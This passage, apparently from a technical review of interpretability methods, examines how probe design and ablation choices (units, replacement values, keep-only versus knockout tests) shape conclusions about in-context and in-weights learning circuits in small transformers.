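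Each training sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query character. One of the two characters always belonged to the query's class. The 12,800 classes kept the same labels throughout training, so a network could use the prompt or its memory. Singh and colleagues then tested the networks on four kinds of sequence:

- In the ICL test, 0 and 1 replaced the usual labels, so that memory was useless.
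- In the IWL test, neither the query's class nor its label appeared in the context.
- In a third test, the correct label appeared in the context, but next to a character from another class.
- In the "Flip" test, the two characters in the context had swapped labels, so that the prompt contradicted memory.

Performance on the ICL test rose and then fell, as in the 2023 experiments. Accuracy on the IWL test, which should have risen if pure memory had taken over, reached only 0.08 per cent, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one. That is ten times the chance level of 1 in 12,800 but far too low to explain how the networks solved the training task. On the third test, however, they scored 98.7 per cent when choosing between the two labels in the context, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

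The networks had learned to use a label in the prompt even without its matching character, a strategy Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights store which label belongs to the query, but the network outputs that label only if it appears in the prompt. Heads in the second layer attend from the query to the correct label, regardless of which character is next to it, and copy it to the output. When the researchers forced a head to attend to one of the two labels, the network output that label.

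The Flip test showed when this hybrid replaced lookup. Early in training, the networks mostly gave the label assigned in the prompt, and by the end they almost always gave the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

Lookup and the hybrid use nearly the same second layer, but the first layer changes. First-layer heads at each label attend to the preceding character during the in-context phase, as α does in the smaller model, and later attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues tested this by moving weights between checkpoints from the same training run. Giving earlier networks the final second layer hardly altered their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the embedding and first layer at any point stopped the behaviour from changing, even though the second layer continued to change. Singh (2025)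 counts two of three sub-circuits as shared between in-context learning and the later strategies in the doctoral thesis *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*.

The shared parts also help lookup to develop. On data that only lookup could solve, networks trained from scratch got stuck at a loss of about $\ln 2$, which Singh and colleagues identify in their conference slides as the loss from guessing between the two labels. Networks that started with the second layer of a network that had ended up using the hybrid learned quickly. Because the two strategies share these parts, ablating the second-layer heads would damage both and couldn't show which one the network had been using.

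Limiting the choice to two labels can also reveal a memory too weak to detect when the network chooses among all 12,800. When Singh and colleagues removed all the attention heads, the remaining direct path from embedding to output picked the correct label 62 per cent of the time on the third test. No information from the context could reach the output, so this must have been pure in-weights learning. The direct path contributed little in the intact network, where removing it alone lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent.

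### Probes for more than two strategies

A researcher with only two probes could easily misclassify the hybrid. In the next table, the memorised pairs are *a* and *b*, *c* and *d*, and *e* and *f*. The other letters are rare tokens, and a dash means the strategy gives no particular answer.

| Sequence | Lookup | Pure recall | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*r s, t u, r*" | *s* | – | – |
| "*c d, e f, a*" | – | *b* | – |
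| "*c b, e d, a*" | – | *b* | *b* |
| "*a d, c b, a*" | *d* | *b* | *b* |
| "*a d, c f, a*" | *d* | *b* | – |

If the IWL probe uses sequences like "*c d, e f, a*", a network that relies only on the hybrid fails both probes and seems to have neither ability, even though it could answer ordinary sequences with common tokens. If the IWL probe uses sequences like "*c b, e d, a*", the same network passes it and looks as if it used pure recall. Comparing results on the two versions reveals the hybrid, because only its answer depends on whether *b* is in the prompt. The same comparison works for the two conflict sequences.

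A low ICL score on its own is even less informative. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) interprets high loss and low accuracy on in-context tests as a sign that its model has switched to in-weights learning. It also finds that the model's weights no longer resemble the paper's construction for an in-context algorithm. This supports the claim that the model has stopped using that algorithm, but the replacement could be either a hybrid or pure memory.

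A third probe doesn't help if two strategies give the same answer on it. Malu and colleagues test for blind copying by shuffling the labels in the context, then measuring how closely the model's answer matches any label except the one next to the most relevant example. Those labels include the correct translation, so a model that ignored the context and translated correctly from its weights could score as a copier. This doesn't seem to have dominated their results, since copying scores fell in models whose in-weights scores rose, but leaving the correct translation out of the context would remove the doubt.

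Another way to look for the hybrid in the small transformer is to check which of the 28 directions grew. One of them puts the pattern $C$ in the second attention layer and reads the embeddings directly. It would make the query *a* attend to *b* anywhere in the prompt, and γ would then raise the logit for *b*. Musat and colleagues found that only α, β, γ and δ grew appreciably, so their model probably doesn't rely on this hybrid. Their two probes alone could not have ruled it out.

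A more general remedy is to compare the network's output with what each candidate strategy would predict. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Two of its four candidates infer which training process generated the sequence and use that process's memorised statistics, while the other two estimate the statistics from the sequence itself. Within each group, one candidate counts single symbols and the other counts neighbouring pairs. Experiments also need to report the distance between the network's output and the closest candidate, because even the best match can be poor. A large distance would suggest that the network uses a strategy not among the candidates.

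## Choosing the unit to ablate and what replaces it

A probe score after an ablation depends on how large a part the researcher removes and what the later layers receive in its place. In the small transformer, either deleting β or ablating the whole second head stops lookup, but the two resulting networks give different outputs on the same probe, and one of them still favours tokens from the prompt.

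### Heads, edges and activation subspaces

A whole attention head is the simplest unit to remove, because the researcher only has to replace the vector it adds to the residual stream. However, a head may take part in several operations or share one with other heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the attention layers of a small language model into functional parts and found that these parts typically span multiple heads. Removing a head also changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't show which route carried the effect.

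An edge is the connection from one component to one later component. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that ablating an edge changes only what that one destination receives. The small transformer has 12 edges if queries, keys and values count separately: three into the first head, six into the second and three into the output matrix. Lookup needs the first head's record only as a key in the second head, which a researcher can test by removing just the edge from the first head to the second head's keys.

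Edges are still too coarse for some questions about this model. The edge from the embeddings to the output can carry both the pattern $C$, which recalls the query's partner, and the pattern $I^{(t)}$, which would repeat the query itself. Removing the edge removes both. A researcher could instead ablate whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is why Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

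An activation subspace is a set of directions in the vector that a component produces. Replacing only that part of the vector can isolate one piece of information, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. But it doesn't identify the weights that computed the information, and it can affect the output through a route the intact model doesn't use.

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) compares two subspace methods with an ablation of weights. Boundless distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that holds a hypothesised variable, but the researcher must first specify a complete causal graph of the task. Amnesic probing erases whatever a linear classifier could use to read the variable. Circuit probing, the paper's own method, learns a set of weight-matrix columns that, with the other columns removed,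 make a layer's outputs cluster by the variable's value. For the ablation, the researcher deletes only those columns.

Lepori and colleagues tried this on a transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks needed the same intermediate value, and each also needed one of its own. Deleting the circuit for the shared value destroyed performance on both tasks. Deleting the circuit for one task's own value destroyed performance on that task but left some on the other. Amnesic probing did not reveal this structure. The interpretation assumes that the deleted weights do nothing except compute the value, which the researchers consider unlikely to be completely true.

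### Directions, virtual weights and learned components

The directions that Musat and colleagues use can isolate an operation inside a single head. Deleting β, for example, leaves the other 15 directions of the second attention matrix in place. In their five-layer networks, they also found a few "aiding" directions, which raise accuracy slightly by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. Removing whole heads could not have separated these from the main operation. But the directions come from symmetries of the training data, so they are available only for tasks whose symmetries a researcher can work out.

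The weights can also be divided into virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, such as an input token on an output token. A virtual weight is computed by multiplying together all the matrices that connect the two units. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) expands a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing one isolates a very specific connection, but many virtual weights are products of the same matrices, and no edit to the original parameters deletes just one.

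Turner and colleagues' results also suggest that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When they removed the 70 per cent of weights with the smallest estimated effect on the output probabilities, the loss rose by only about 0.01. Removing weights in order of size did much more damage at every level of pruning. So a large coefficient on one of the 28 directions would be a reason to test that direction, but not evidence that the model needs it.

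Parameter decomposition learns the units from the trained network itself. Braun and colleagues introduced a first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, in 2025. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) followed in the same year and was easier to scale. The 2026 successor is adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents,

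$$W_l \approx \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$$

where each term is the outer product of two vectors, so it reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. An extra term holds whatever the sum misses, much as $R$ does for the 28 directions. Groups of subcomponents form components, which should have four properties:

- Together they add up to the network's weights.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
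- Any subset that includes those few is enough to reproduce the output on that input.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

Decomposing the small transformer this way might not give the same units as the theorem. The 16 centred embeddings of the common tokens span 15 dimensions, and $C$ maps this space onto itself, so expressing δ would take at least 15 subcomponents, which the method would then have to group. Since any one query needs only a few of these subcomponents, the method might instead list the memorised associations separately. Bushnaq and colleagues mention earlier work that used a method of this kind to identify induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task, so running it on this model seems feasible. It would be a useful check because the method doesn't rely on the symmetry theorem.

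The third property is stricter than an ordinary keep-only test, because parts outside the circuit can cancel each other. Suppose one such part raises a wrong token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both has no effect, but deleting only one changes the logit by 5. Turner and colleagues found a real case in a unit that responds to newlines. It receives information about position both directly and through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel as the position varies.

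SPD checks for such problems by ablating the supposedly unnecessary parts in random combinations, including partial ablations. VPD searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Each keep-only test on the two-layer model ablates only one combination, so it can't detect parts whose effects cancel.

### Deleting an attention direction makes attention uniform

Setting a coefficient to zero has different consequences in different matrices. If γ or δ is zero, its contribution to the logits disappears. If β is zero and the second attention matrix contains nothing else, every score becomes zero. The softmax then gives

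$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(0)}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(0)} = \frac{1}{i}$$

The second head therefore gives equal weight to every position it can attend to. At the ninth position, where the model outputs its answer, the head copies an average of all nine tokens.

The correct answer to the ICL probe sequence "*r s, t u, v w, x y, t*" is *u*. The query *t* occurs twice, so uniform attention raises its logit by 2γ/9 and the logits of the other seven tokens in the prompt by γ/9. If γ is 9, *t* has a logit of 2, the other seven have 1, and the remaining 72 tokens in the vocabulary have 0. The network therefore outputs *t* and gets every such sequence wrong, which is worse than guessing. But the correct token's probability is 0.028, more than double the 0.0125 of a uniform guess, because the average still contains information about which tokens were in the prompt.

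Deleting α leaves even more behind. The first head then attends uniformly, so the record at each position becomes an average of all the tokens so far. From the third position on, these averages include *t*, whose share is highest just after it first appears. The second head can still match the query to these diluted records. The next table gives the results for the same sequence in an idealised network with orthogonal embeddings and β = 5.

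| Deleted part | Where the second head attends from the query | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mostly to *u* | *u* |
| β | 1/9 to each position | *t* |
| α | 0.37 to *t* (two positions), 0.15 to *u*, 0.12 or less to each other token | *t* |
| The second head's output | Mostly to *u*, but with no effect | None, all logits are equal |

With α deleted, accuracy over the whole vocabulary is zero on this sequence, but *u* still has a higher logit than *s*, *w* and *y*, the second tokens of the other pairs. A researcher who compared only those four candidates would conclude that lookup still worked.

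Changing a head's attention scores cannot switch it off, so silencing it requires removing its output or whatever reads that output. The test that keeps only δ is comparatively clean because the output matrix reads only the query's embedding. Both heads still attend uniformly and add averages to the residual stream, but those averages never reach the logits.

### What to put in the gap

When the unit is an activation, the researcher has to choose a value to replace it. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary in most language models. A component may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers may depend on that vector. Zeroing the component's output removes this constant vector along with the part that varies with the input, which can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Adding random noise to the embeddings, another common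 method, can also put them in such a state.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input. Both preserve information that is the same across the chosen inputs and usually keep the network closer to its normal range.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement can change whether an edge appears to belong to a circuit. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are *x*. One edge supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every input. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so by that test the edge belongs to the circuit, but resampling leaves the information intact and makes the edge appear unnecessary. Earlier researchers counted the edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested three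 search algorithms that all used or approximated resampling, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too.

Resampling can also insert false information. Miller and colleagues tested a language model circuit for naming which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0 per cent, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and promoted that sport.

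The same thing could happen in the small transformer. After "*c d, e f, g h, i j, a*", δ favours the memorised answer *b*. Suppose a researcher replaces the second head's output with its output from another sequence, where it copied *d*. This raises the logit of *d* by γ. If γ is larger than δ, the network answers *d*, and recall looks broken although the weights it uses are unchanged.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

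$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(x; c)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x; c)$ is the loss on input $x$ when the constant $c$ replaces the component's activation. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower average loss than $c^*$. Resampling cannot either, if the researcher draws the replacement independently of the input, because its expected loss is an average over many possible constants. Using $c^*$ minimizes the damage from an unsuitable constant, so the remaining loss reflects what the network loses when the component can no longer respond to the input.

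An optimal constant can still carry information about the test set. If most answers are names, for example, the best constant may promote names in general. A keep-only test that removes many components also involves fitting many constants, which might compensate for something missing from the circuit. Reporting the score with mean ablation as well would help reveal this.

For the second head of the idealised small transformer, zero, the mean and the optimal constant are all the same replacement. The mean of the copied token is zero because relabelling the tokens doesn't change the data distribution and the centred embeddings average to zero. Zero is also the optimal constant. The loss is convex in the logits, so averaging a constant over all relabellings can't raise the expected loss, and that average is zero.

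If the same vector replaces the first head's record at every position, all the keys that β reads are identical and all the scores are equal. The second head then attends uniformly and copies an average of the prompt, even if the vector is the least damaging constant.

### Olsson and colleagues' frozen attention patterns

Olsson and colleagues dealt with this side effect in 2022 by controlling where later heads attended. Their main results come from a pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs. In the first, they record every head's attention weights. In the second, they zero one head's output and force all the heads to use the recorded weights, so the ablation changes what later heads copy but not where they attend. They also ran what they call a full ablation, in which they zeroed a head's output and let everything after it change.

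The reason for this method is mathematical. With the attention weights fixed, each head is a linear operation. In an attention-only model, the logits are then a sum of terms, apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation, and the ablation subtracts every term that contains the removed head. The only term that contains no head comes directly from the current token, so it can't contribute to in-context learning. All in-context learning must therefore come from the heads.

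Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is late in a text than early on. Removing induction heads greatly reduced this score. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from these heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues explain that context can help predict some tokens that the model could also predict without it, so damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for in-context learning to improve. A higher score after an ablation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become better at using the prompt.

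Freezing attention patterns also hides part of the induction circuit. In the small transformer, the first head's record affects lookup only by directing the second head's attention. If a researcher zeroes the first head's output but keeps the second head's recorded attention, the second head still copies *u*, so the first head appears to contribute nothing, although lookup can't work without it. A full ablation detects this dependence but also makes the second head's attention uniform, so running both versions gives more information than running either alone.

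Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning "only suggestive" for models with feed-forward blocks. These blocks are nonlinear, so the logits are not a sum of separate contributions from heads. Removing a head could shift the input to a block enough to disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. They also describe a block that needs information from either of two heads and works reasonably well when one is missing, so removing the heads one at a time understates their importance. They had no ablation results for their largest models, and their argument for those models rested mainly on correlations.

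Another option is to replace a component with an idealised version of its supposed function. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes such a test on two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the first head's attention scores with exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, the simple description, attention to the first token and to exact matches, recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10.

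### Six choices and one circuit's score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation:

1. how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
3. which replacement value to use
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
5. whether to damage a normal run, or to restore normal activations in a run on an altered input
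6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the next word should be "Mary". The score is the circuit's logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside the circuit at specific token positions and obtained 87 per cent, which suggests that the circuit is nearly complete.

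Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. When they ablated edges at specific positions, which best matches how Wang and colleagues had described the circuit, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position tended to give lower scores than ablating at specific positions. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

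The score also depended on whether one averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives $2/2.25$, or 89 per cent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 138. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Results varied so widely between sentences that a good average could hide many poor matches.

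Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to choose the right name. They also say that a circuit specified by edges or positions needs to be tested at that level.

In later work, optimal ablation gives a principled way to choose a constant but leaves the other five choices open, and VPD tests many combinations of ablations instead of relying on one. The definition in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* fixes the replacement baseline, so a claim about a circuit also has to specify the test. Researchers have not settled on one standard, and the scores Li and Subramani obtained with zero ablation are not directly comparable with those Gao and Gao obtained with mean ablation.

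## Choosing which subsets to keep and which to knock out

The claim that an ablation score supports about a subset depends on what else the researcher removed. Keep-only tests, knockout tests, and tests that remove single parts from a subset that already runs alone each support a different kind of claim.

### Three claims about a subset

As before, $A$ is the set of all removable parts, which for the small transformer means the 28 directions and the remainder $R$. With $f(K)$ for the score when only the parts in $K$ remain, a researcher can make three claims about a subset $S$:

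- $S$ is sufficient in isolation if $f(S)$ is close to $f(A)$.
- $S$ is necessary within the full model if $f(A \setminus S)$ is far below $f(A)$.
- A part $s$ is necessary within the subset if $f(S \setminus \{s\})$ is far below $f(S)$.

None of these claims implies another, as four invented networks show. The last column applies the third claim to every part of $S$.

| Network | Subset $S$ | Sufficient in isolation | Necessary within the full model | Every part necessary within $S$ |
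|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete lookup circuits | One of the circuits | Yes | No | Yes |
| One lookup circuit | β alone | No | Yes | No |
| One lookup circuit | The circuit and an idle direction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two heads that each supply half of the correct logit | One of the heads | No | Yes | Yes |

The row for β ends in "No" because β alone already scores zero, so removing it from the subset changes nothing. However, the intact network can't do lookup without β.

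Musat and colleagues' results show that α, β and γ alone are enough for most of the model's lookup. Lookup fails when any one of the three is missing from the subset, so each is necessary within that subset. But every test kept only a chosen subset and removed the rest, so the results don't show what would happen if only α, β or γ were removed from the full model.

### Parts that work together, replace each other or add up

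Suppose a network has two removable parts, and the score is the correct token's lead over a wrong token. The lead is 0 with neither part and 10 with both. If both parts are needed, as in an AND gate, each alone gives 0. If either part is enough, as in an OR gate, each alone gives 10. If their contributions add, part 1 alone might give 6 and part 2 alone might give 4.

| | Both needed (AND) | Either enough (OR) | Contributions add |
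|---|---|---|---|
| Score with only part 1 kept | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Score with part 1 knocked out | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Keep-only verdict on part 1 | Not sufficient | Sufficient | Partly sufficient |
| Knockout verdict on part 1 | Necessary | Not necessary | Partly necessary |
| Smallest subset that gives the full score | Both parts | Either part | Both parts |
| Smallest subset whose removal brings the score to 0 | Either part | Both parts | Both parts |

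A researcher would wrongly dismiss part 1 of an AND gate after running only the keep-only test, or part 1 of an OR gate after running only the knockout.

Removing the parts separately and then together distinguishes the three cases. The interaction is the damage from removing both parts minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. It is $10 - (10 + 10) = -10$ for the AND gate, $10 - (0 + 0) = 10$ for the OR gate and $10 - (6 + 4) = 0$ when contributions add. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use similar interaction terms in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to find backup heads, which matter only after other heads have been removed.

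On the ICL probe, the small transformer's α, β and γ behave like an AND gate, while lookup and memory contribute additively to the logits.

However, additive parts can look like different logic gates when the measure is accuracy. Suppose two parts add 6 and 4 to the correct token's logit. If the strongest wrong token has a logit of 8, the network is right only with both parts, as with an AND gate. If that logit is 3, either part is enough, as with an OR gate. If it is 5, part 1 alone is enough and part 2 alone isn't, so part 2 seems to do nothing. A continuous score avoids this confusion.

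δ scores 0.99 on the IWL probe, while the intact model scores 0.22. Neither an AND nor an OR gate can explain this, because adding parts to such a gate never lowers its output. Some of the deleted weights must have suppressed the memorised answer, like an additive part with a negative contribution.

### Why a search from one side misses parts

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the three cases to the edges of a circuit, calling them AND, OR and ADDER gates. They compare two ways of searching for a circuit. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces activations with ones from an altered input. Denoising starts from a run on the altered input and restores normal activations.

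Noising a single edge resembles a knockout, so it reveals every edge of an AND gate. It misses the edges of an OR gate, because replacing one has no effect while the other still works. Denoising a single edge resembles a keep-only test. It reveals the edges of an OR gate but misses those of an AND gate, because restoring one has no effect until the other is also restored. Both methods find additive edges.

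Most search methods use noising. Those that test edges one at a time and delete the ones that seem unimportant find only part of an OR gate. Noising the first edge has no effect, so they delete it. The other edge then becomes essential and they keep it, so the order of testing determines which edge ends up in the circuit. Methods that use gradients to score all the edges at once can miss the whole gate.

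Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and compare the results. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two searches must return about the same number of edges, or additive edges will be mislabeled.

The gate labels were tested on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two random edges into the same component, repeated 30 times. With AND gates, removing one edge changed the output about as much as removing two. With OR gates, removing one had little effect. With additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results partly agree with the labels by construction, because the labels are themselves based on the effects of intervening on edges. The functions of the heads provide more independent support. OR gates received input almost exclusively from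 heads with the same function, while AND gates typically combined different functions.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, so missing OR-gate edges could not be detected from the faithfulness score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better than existing ones.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

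The task comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who found a circuit of 26 attention heads for it. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Being able to do the task alone was clearly not enough to show that a circuit contained everything relevant, so they proposed three criteria. For a circuit $C$, with $f$ as the average logit difference between the two names:

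- Faithfulness requires $|f(A) - f(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires $|f(C \setminus K) - f(A \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of $C$. The circuit and the full model must stay similar when both lose the same parts.
- Minimality requires that for every part $v$ in $C$ there is some $K$, not containing $v$, for which $|f(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - f(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Each part must matter in at least one setting.

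The OR gate shows why the last two criteria involve $K$. The circuit that contains only part 1 is faithful, since it scores 10. But if $K$ is part 1, removing it leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the full network still has part 2 and scores 10, so the circuit is incomplete. In the circuit with both parts, part 1 looks superfluous when $K$ is empty, because removing it changes nothing while part 2 is there. If $K$ is part 2, removing part 1 as well lowers the score from 10 to 0, so part 1 passes.

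A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues removed the same subset from the circuit and the model, then compared their scores. Random subsets and whole classes of heads with the same function produced only small differences. Before any heads were removed, the circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the model's score of 3.56. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the difference as large as possible, the two scores differed by up to 3.09. Every head passed the test of minimality, but some changed the score by only about 1 per cent.

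Completeness is much easier to test on the small transformer's lookup circuit. The set of α, β and γ has eight subsets, including the empty one, so the test needs 16 scores. Musat and colleagues report five. The 11 missing scores include all seven for knockouts that remove some or all of the circuit and leave the rest of the model in place.

Chen and colleagues use "completeness" in a weaker sense. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the full model destroys the ability, which is roughly Wang and colleagues' criterion with $K = C$ only. One part of an AND gate is complete under this definition because the ability fails without it, but Wang and colleagues would reject that circuit because it can't produce the ability alone.

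*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that even the stricter criteria can give strange results. In one example, one part does the task perfectly, and two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. If only one of those two is present, the score is zero. All three parts together are faithful, complete and minimal, since removing +1 or −1 alone ruins the score. But the useful part by itself also meets all three criteria. The useful part together with −1 counts as incomplete, and removing −1 makes it complete.

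If the researcher treats +1 and −1 as one unit, they cancel, so the unit makes no difference and the larger circuit is no longer minimal. Minimality therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Niels and Iván suggest testing groups of parts as well as single parts.

### Double dissociation

With only α, β and γ, the small transformer scores 0.75 on the ICL probe and 0.10 on the IWL probe. With only δ, it scores 0.01 and 0.99. Neuropsychologists call a crossed pattern like this a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes a double dissociation as a case where damage to one brain area impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a different area does the reverse. The standard example is that damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

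In 1988 the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice defended double dissociations as especially good evidence about the structure of the mind. A single dissociation can occur even when two tasks use the same system, because mild damage can abolish performance on the more demanding task and spare the other. A double dissociation, in which each of two patients does better than the other on one task, is harder to explain this way. If both scores depend only on the capacity that remains, and neither score falls as capacity rises, then a patient who does better on one task has more capacity and can't do worse on the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a version of this result for measures of perception.

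A crossed result can rule out a single shared capacity without showing that each task has its own module. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that derived the meanings of words from their spelling. Damage to its feed-forward connections mainly affected abstract words, and damage to its recurrent connections mainly affected concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more semantic features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. The dissociation revealed a real division between two kinds of connection, but a researcher could easily have mistaken it for a division between separate modules for concrete and abstract words, which the network didn't have.

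This objection also applies to the small transformer. The ICL probe contains only rare tokens and the IWL probe only common ones. A network with one part for rare tokens and another for common tokens would give the same crossed scores, even if both parts did lookup. The formulas are evidence against this explanation, since δ uses only the query and β matches both rare and common tokens. A direct test would use common tokens in new pairs, such as "*a d, c f, a*", with only α, β and γ kept. If these directions do lookup in general, the network should answer *d*.

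Another objection is that apparent double dissociations can arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a single-mechanism network in which random variation in performance produces them at the extremes. Neuropsychologists study whichever patients they can find, and unusual cases attract attention, but researchers who delete parts of a network can choose the parts in advance. Musat and colleagues chose α, β, γ and δ because their coefficients grew during training, so the objection has little force here. It would apply if someone tried all 3,276 sets of three directions and reported the one with the most striking scores.

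*What can we infer from double dissociations?* (Dunn and Kirsner, 2003) returns to a question the pair had studied in 1988. Kadlec and van Rooij credit the earlier work with showing that a stronger pattern, the reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. In a reversed association, two scores move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. The stronger pattern matters because the argument from a single capacity assumes that more capacity never harms either task. If more capacity helps one task and harms the other, a single capacity can produce crossed scores.

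That can happen when lookup competes with memory. Take a network with δ = 6 and a version of the IWL probe that contains a misleading pair, such as "*a d*". If γ is 8, the network passes the ICL probe but incorrectly outputs *d* on the IWL probe. If γ is 0, it fails the ICL probe but correctly outputs *b* from its weights on the IWL probe. Changing only γ reverses both results, even though both networks have stored the correct pair equally well.

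Dissociations can also mislead when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to the parts of a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically won't reveal such a system's modules. Researchers can partly address this in neural networks by inspecting the parts directly, which neuropsychologists could rarely do. Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each inference from a deficit on its merits and in light of other evidence.

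The published result for the small transformer also differs from the neuropsychological pattern because the researchers kept only one subset at a time instead of knocking it out. Keeping one subset would be the same as knocking out the other if the two made up the whole network, but they leave out 24 directions and $R$. A double dissociation in the neuropsychologists' sense would require that, with everything else intact, knocking out δ spares lookup and knocking out α, β and γ spares recall.

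### Greedy elimination in the five-layer networks

In their five-layer networks, Musat and colleagues had to choose among 1,428 directions instead of 28. Each additional layer doubles the number of places that a query or key can read from, so the five attention matrices have $4(1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 1{,}364$ directions, and the output matrix has another 64. The researchers used a greedy search, which makes the cheapest deletion at each step and never reverses it:

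1. Project the trained weights onto the 1,428 directions and delete the remainder.
2. Take away each remaining direction in turn, in random order, measure the loss on a fixed batch of sequences, and put the direction back.
3. Delete the direction whose absence gives the lowest loss. To save time, delete a direction immediately if the loss without it is no more than 1 per cent above the current loss.
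4. Repeat until even the cheapest deletion would push the loss to a set limit.

The search takes at most about a million measurements, while there are $2^{1428}$ possible subsets. Musat and colleagues set the loss limit at 100 without stating its units. A total cross-entropy over 64 sequences, or about 1.6 per sequence, would make more sense than an average. The limit can't be an average because guessing evenly among the 48 tokens gives a loss of only 3.87, so the search would hardly ever stop.

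The networks had to do two lookups in a row, as in "*b c, a b, a*", where *a* leads to *b* and *b* leads to *c*. Of the textbook circuit's four directions, one attends to the previous token, two perform the matches and one reads out the answer.

| What remains | Accuracy of the first network | Accuracy of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
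| Directions kept by the search | 0.922 (seven directions) | 0.844 (five directions) |
| The four textbook directions | 0.594 | 0.719 |

The three extra directions in the first network and the one in the second are the "aiding" directions. Musat and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as marginal in their main text, but their appendix calls it "much more than a slight refinement", which fits the numbers better. All eight accuracies are consistent with a test on 64 sequences. If the test was that size, the first network got one fewer sequence right with the seven directions than it did as trained, a negligible difference, and 21 fewer with the four textbook directions than with the seven. In the second network, the aiding direction accounts for eight sequences, so its contribution is less certain.

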